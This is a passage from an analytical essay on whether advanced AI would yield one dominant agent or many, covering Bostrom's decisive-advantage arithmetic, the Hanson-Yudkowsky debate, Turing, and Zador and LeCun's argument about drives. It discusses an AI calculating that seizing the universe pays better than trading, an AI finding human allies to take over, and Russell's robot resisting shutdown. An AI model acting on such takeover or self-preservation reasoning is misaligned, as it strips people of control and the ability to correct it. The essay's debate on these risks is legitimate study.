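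On a pure exponential path, however, the ratio never changes. A leader that is 1.4 times ahead now will be 1.4 times ahead in ten years. For the ratio to grow, each doubling has to come faster than the one before, as happens in a simple model Bostrom gives. Capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was. If a second project follows the same curve six months later, it is only about a fifth less capable than the leader when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader is at a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is still at less than four times that level.

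That advantage is temporary unless the leader acts on it. In the model, the follower also grows a thousandfold six months later, while physical limits must eventually slow the leader's growth. A leader that wants to stay ahead would have to use those months to disable its rival. The fourth step of Bostrom's argument, about the leader's willingness to do this, therefore matters as much as the mathematics.

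"Capability" has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say how large a ratio would be decisive. Paul Christiano, who later wrote *What Failure Looks Like*, tried to estimate this in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post. He reasoned that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method makes up for the group's size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

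If productivity rises in step with capability, a six-month lead yields a 10,000-fold gain only if capability doubles about every two weeks. A larger budget lowers the requirement. A project that spends 100 billion dollars a year needs a 100-fold gain, which a doubling every four weeks would provide. Christiano's figure is therefore a serious obstacle for a small team working in secret, but less of one for the richest companies or a government.

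One commenter on the post, diegocaleiro, objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world, because it could concentrate on a decisive part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's property than the firm was to rob them. Other readers argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. European diseases and local people who hated their rulers also helped the conquerors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, answered that an AI could find human allies too.

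Because so much depends on speed, some people want to choose it deliberately. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a deal between the major powers, under which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The proposal lists the concentration of power among the problems this would ease, and the formula gives that claim some support. If the same growth takes ten times as long, a doubling time of one month becomes ten months, and the advantage from a six-month lead falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of about 1.5.

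### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, criticized the assumption that the two projects have no contact. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the improvements to itself and burst out once it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about the technology and had a head start of many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early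 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Its lead is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins make later ones easier. Its lead is smaller if firms buy from each other, follow common standards, or can see and copy what works for their rivals. He called this last condition "info leaks". He thought information had become leakier over time, which explained why the pioneers of farming and industry were much less dominant than the first living things, which seem to have eliminated every other form of life. He expected leaks to help limit leads in future too.

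In the formula, leaks limit the leader's head start. If a rival can copy everything the leader does after one month, the leader is never more than one month ahead, whatever its original head start. With monthly doubling, a leader that started six months ahead has its advantage cut from 64 times to 2. With weekly doubling, a four-week delay still leaves the leader 16 times ahead. Leaks prevent a single winner only if they are fast compared with the doubling time, so a delay too short to matter in an ordinary industry might be long enough to produce a single winner in an intelligence explosion.

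Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody takes everything even if all the participants keep their work secret. In the second, progress is steeper, and one participant will pull ahead unless they share their work. In the third, progress has cliffs, so a participant who has shared everything up to a certain day can make one more discovery and then take over the world. He put molecular nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

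Hanson was not persuaded, and put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1%. He guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He objected that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that nobody had tested on other events. Yudkowsky replied that some events have no precedent, and that nothing in the history of the universe before the first self-copying molecule would have led an observer to expect birds.

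Neither of them could settle this with a calculation, because they disagreed about which past events an intelligence explosion would resemble. The single-winner picture is therefore supported by an argument but not proven. Hanson's view later became common. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo responds to an objection he had often heard, that one project could not out-innovate the rest of the world and that coalitions would form against any leader. As the title indicates, he disagrees. Bostrom's example of the nine months and the three partly supports him, since it produces a single winner even though the transition takes longer than days or weeks.

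### Why models start with one agent

Another reason for writers on AI risk to picture one agent is that the mathematics is easier. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, starts with one agent facing a world that does not plan. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. With two agents, the best action for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and there may be several stable outcomes or none that suits them both.

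Yudkowsky used the simple version in his debate with Hanson. He considered an AI with a decisive first-mover advantage and goals that conflict with ours. It would get 10 units of whatever it values if it shared its technology and traded, and 1,000 if it took over the universe, so he expected it to take over.

The figures assume that the takeover succeeds. If it might fail, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, taking over is still the better choice when the chance of success is above 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. If rivals would also punish a failed attempt at a cost of 1,000 units, the chance of success has to exceed 50.5%. The same AI with the same goals would therefore behave quite differently in a world with strong rivals. Hanson made a similar point in his reply, saying that if an AI by definition sees itself in a total war, then of course it will fight and not trade.

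Critch and Russell wrote that Russell's own model, with one human and one machine, was not enough, and that safety required analysis at many scales of organisation at once. Their earlier remark about most research papers seems easier to understand given this. A researcher who wants to prove a theorem or run a clean experiment on an AI's goals will begin with one system, whether or not films such as *2001* have influenced her.

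The single-agent picture is common because it is convenient, which is no reason to think it accurate. Physics students first learn about motion without friction, but an engineer who ignored friction would design bad brakes. Anyone who objects that films made the single agent seem natural could say much the same about textbooks.

### Turing's machines

If thinking about intelligent machines readily leads to the idea of a single dominant agent, the earliest serious warnings should perhaps include it. Turing's 1951 talk is a good test because it came before SAGE and nearly all the relevant fiction. He did mention Butler's *Erewhon*, though, so he was not free of literary influence.

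Turing imagined a population of machines rather than a single one. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he spoke of "the machines" in the plural, and in the same talk he supposed that they would not die and would sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Butler had also imagined many machines in 1863, and so had Karel Čapek in *R.U.R.* (1921), a play in which robots destroy the human race.

Turing did not imagine a single ruler, which counts against the strictest version of the common-cause view. In 1951 there were only a handful of computers in the world, all of them huge, and he worked in Manchester with one of the first. If large, rare machines led people to imagine a single ruler, he should have imagined one too. His example also counts, less strongly, against the idea that the single agent is obvious to anyone who thinks clearly about the subject.

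Turing's talk contains part of Bostrom's first step, since he expected machines to overtake people quickly once they could think. He did not discuss what would happen between the first machine to do so and the second. The single ruler appears in the work of Good, who came to the intelligence explosion through neural networks, and of Cade, and both were writing about competition between countries. Rivalry seems to be what Turing's account lacked. We would expect this whether the picture came from an argument that has rivalry as a premise or was suggested by the Cold War, since Good and Cade took their rivals from the Cold War.

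The plural is weak evidence. People who speak of "the machines" often mean the whole class, without intending to say how many there will be or whether they will cooperate. Turing may never have considered either question.

### The argument about drives

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed the films and the theory together in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The article makes two kinds of point that deserve separate treatment.

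One argument about drives is that intelligence, the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, does not supply the goal. Humans connect intelligence with dominance because they descend from violent primates, among whom clever individuals rose in rank. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans are mostly solitary. Since AI systems did not go through natural selection, they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

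Yudkowsky had said much of this in 2001, when he argued that rebellion comes naturally only to creatures that evolved. The disagreement is about what follows from that, because Russell's coffee-fetching robot needs only a goal and some foresight to resist shutdown, not an instinct. Zador and LeCun do not address that case. They cite Asimov's First Law of Robotics as a sign that he understood that people choose the goals. Yet in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" the machines quietly take charge of the world because they follow that law. The story shows that a takeover is compatible with obedience to a goal, though it is not evidence about real machines.

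The authors also describe two film computers, HAL and Skynet, and say that science fiction has almost turned the link between intelligence and self-preservation into a law of nature. But they blame the confusion mainly on our evolutionary history, and deleting the paragraph about films would not weaken the argument about drives. They do not claim that Bostrom or anybody else got the theory from a film.

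Even if they are right about drives, they have not refuted Bostrom's argument for a singleton. They dispute the claim that the winner would have goals of its own, but do not discuss whether there would be one winner. They also accept that superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. A government with a perfectly obedient AI could still form a singleton if it were six months ahead and capability doubled every week.

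They also claim that worry about the Terminator distracts people from likelier harms, including new weapons and lost jobs. Irina Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that people overestimate the danger of an autonomous AI wiping out humanity and greatly underestimate the harm from existing algorithms, such as the loss of privacy. In a footnote she partly blames popular science fiction for the related habit of attributing feelings and consciousness to AI. These complaints are about how people divide their attention, and they would have some force even if Bostrom were right, because a real danger can still get too much attention.

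### Does a fictional origin count against an idea?

Defenders of the single-agent picture can answer the whole historical inquiry by saying that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, regardless of the dream.

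The critics' best reply applies Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint about films to his own picture. He complained that films present a detailed future without the evidence needed to single it out. If writers singled out the future with one dominant AI because of a film rather than evidence, they may have tested that future carefully and answered every objection to it without working out the alternatives in comparable detail. Kekulé's dream did not cause this problem, because rival chemists were proposing other structures.

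This could distort how confident people are. Suppose someone considers three possible futures and gives a weight of 2 to one dominant AI, 3 to many AIs that together do great harm, and 5 to no catastrophe. The probability of one dominant AI is then 2 in 10, or 20%. Someone who never thought of the second possibility, but kept the other weights the same, would put that probability at 2 in 7, or about 29%. Even if she reasoned soundly about every question she did ask, she would not correct the error.

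It could distort research even more. For instance, evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research supports a single winner only if that evidence is less likely in a world with several winners. If nobody has described that world in detail, nobody can say how likely the evidence would be in it. The alternative then looks vague because the work on it has not been done.

How far this happened differs between the argument and the research. Bostrom opened his chapter by asking whether there would be one superintelligent power or many, and Hanson had argued the case for many to Yudkowsky six years earlier, so the people who argued for a single winner already knew the main alternative. If Critch and Russell are right, though, most of the research papers concentrated on one misaligned system. Some of that imbalance is probably because it is easier to study one system at a time, and fiction would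 have to account for the rest.

Priorities can change before that question is settled. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that an intelligence explosion may be coming but warns against being "a single-issue voter on AI", because the challenges it would bring could interact in confusing ways. People can act on that advice by funding more work on scenarios with many AIs, whatever first drew attention to the scenario with one.

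Whether the single-agent picture is true depends on how fast capability doubles, how quickly discoveries leak, whether copies of an AI act together, and what a leader would do with its lead. The reply addresses none of these. Even if Bostrom had taken the whole scenario from *Colossus*, monthly doubling would still produce the 64-fold advantage, and Engelbart's team would still have broken up.

Hanson noted one exception, "total tech wars". He wrote that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, because the others then have to act accordingly. Governments that expect a single winner will keep their discoveries secret and refuse to cooperate. This slows the leaks that keep competitors level and makes a single winner more likely. Yudkowsky agreed that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling, but only for the middle of his three kinds of technology, where the outcome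 depends on sharing. If AI is that kind of technology, and if films taught officials to expect a single dominant machine, the films would have helped cause the outcome they depicted.
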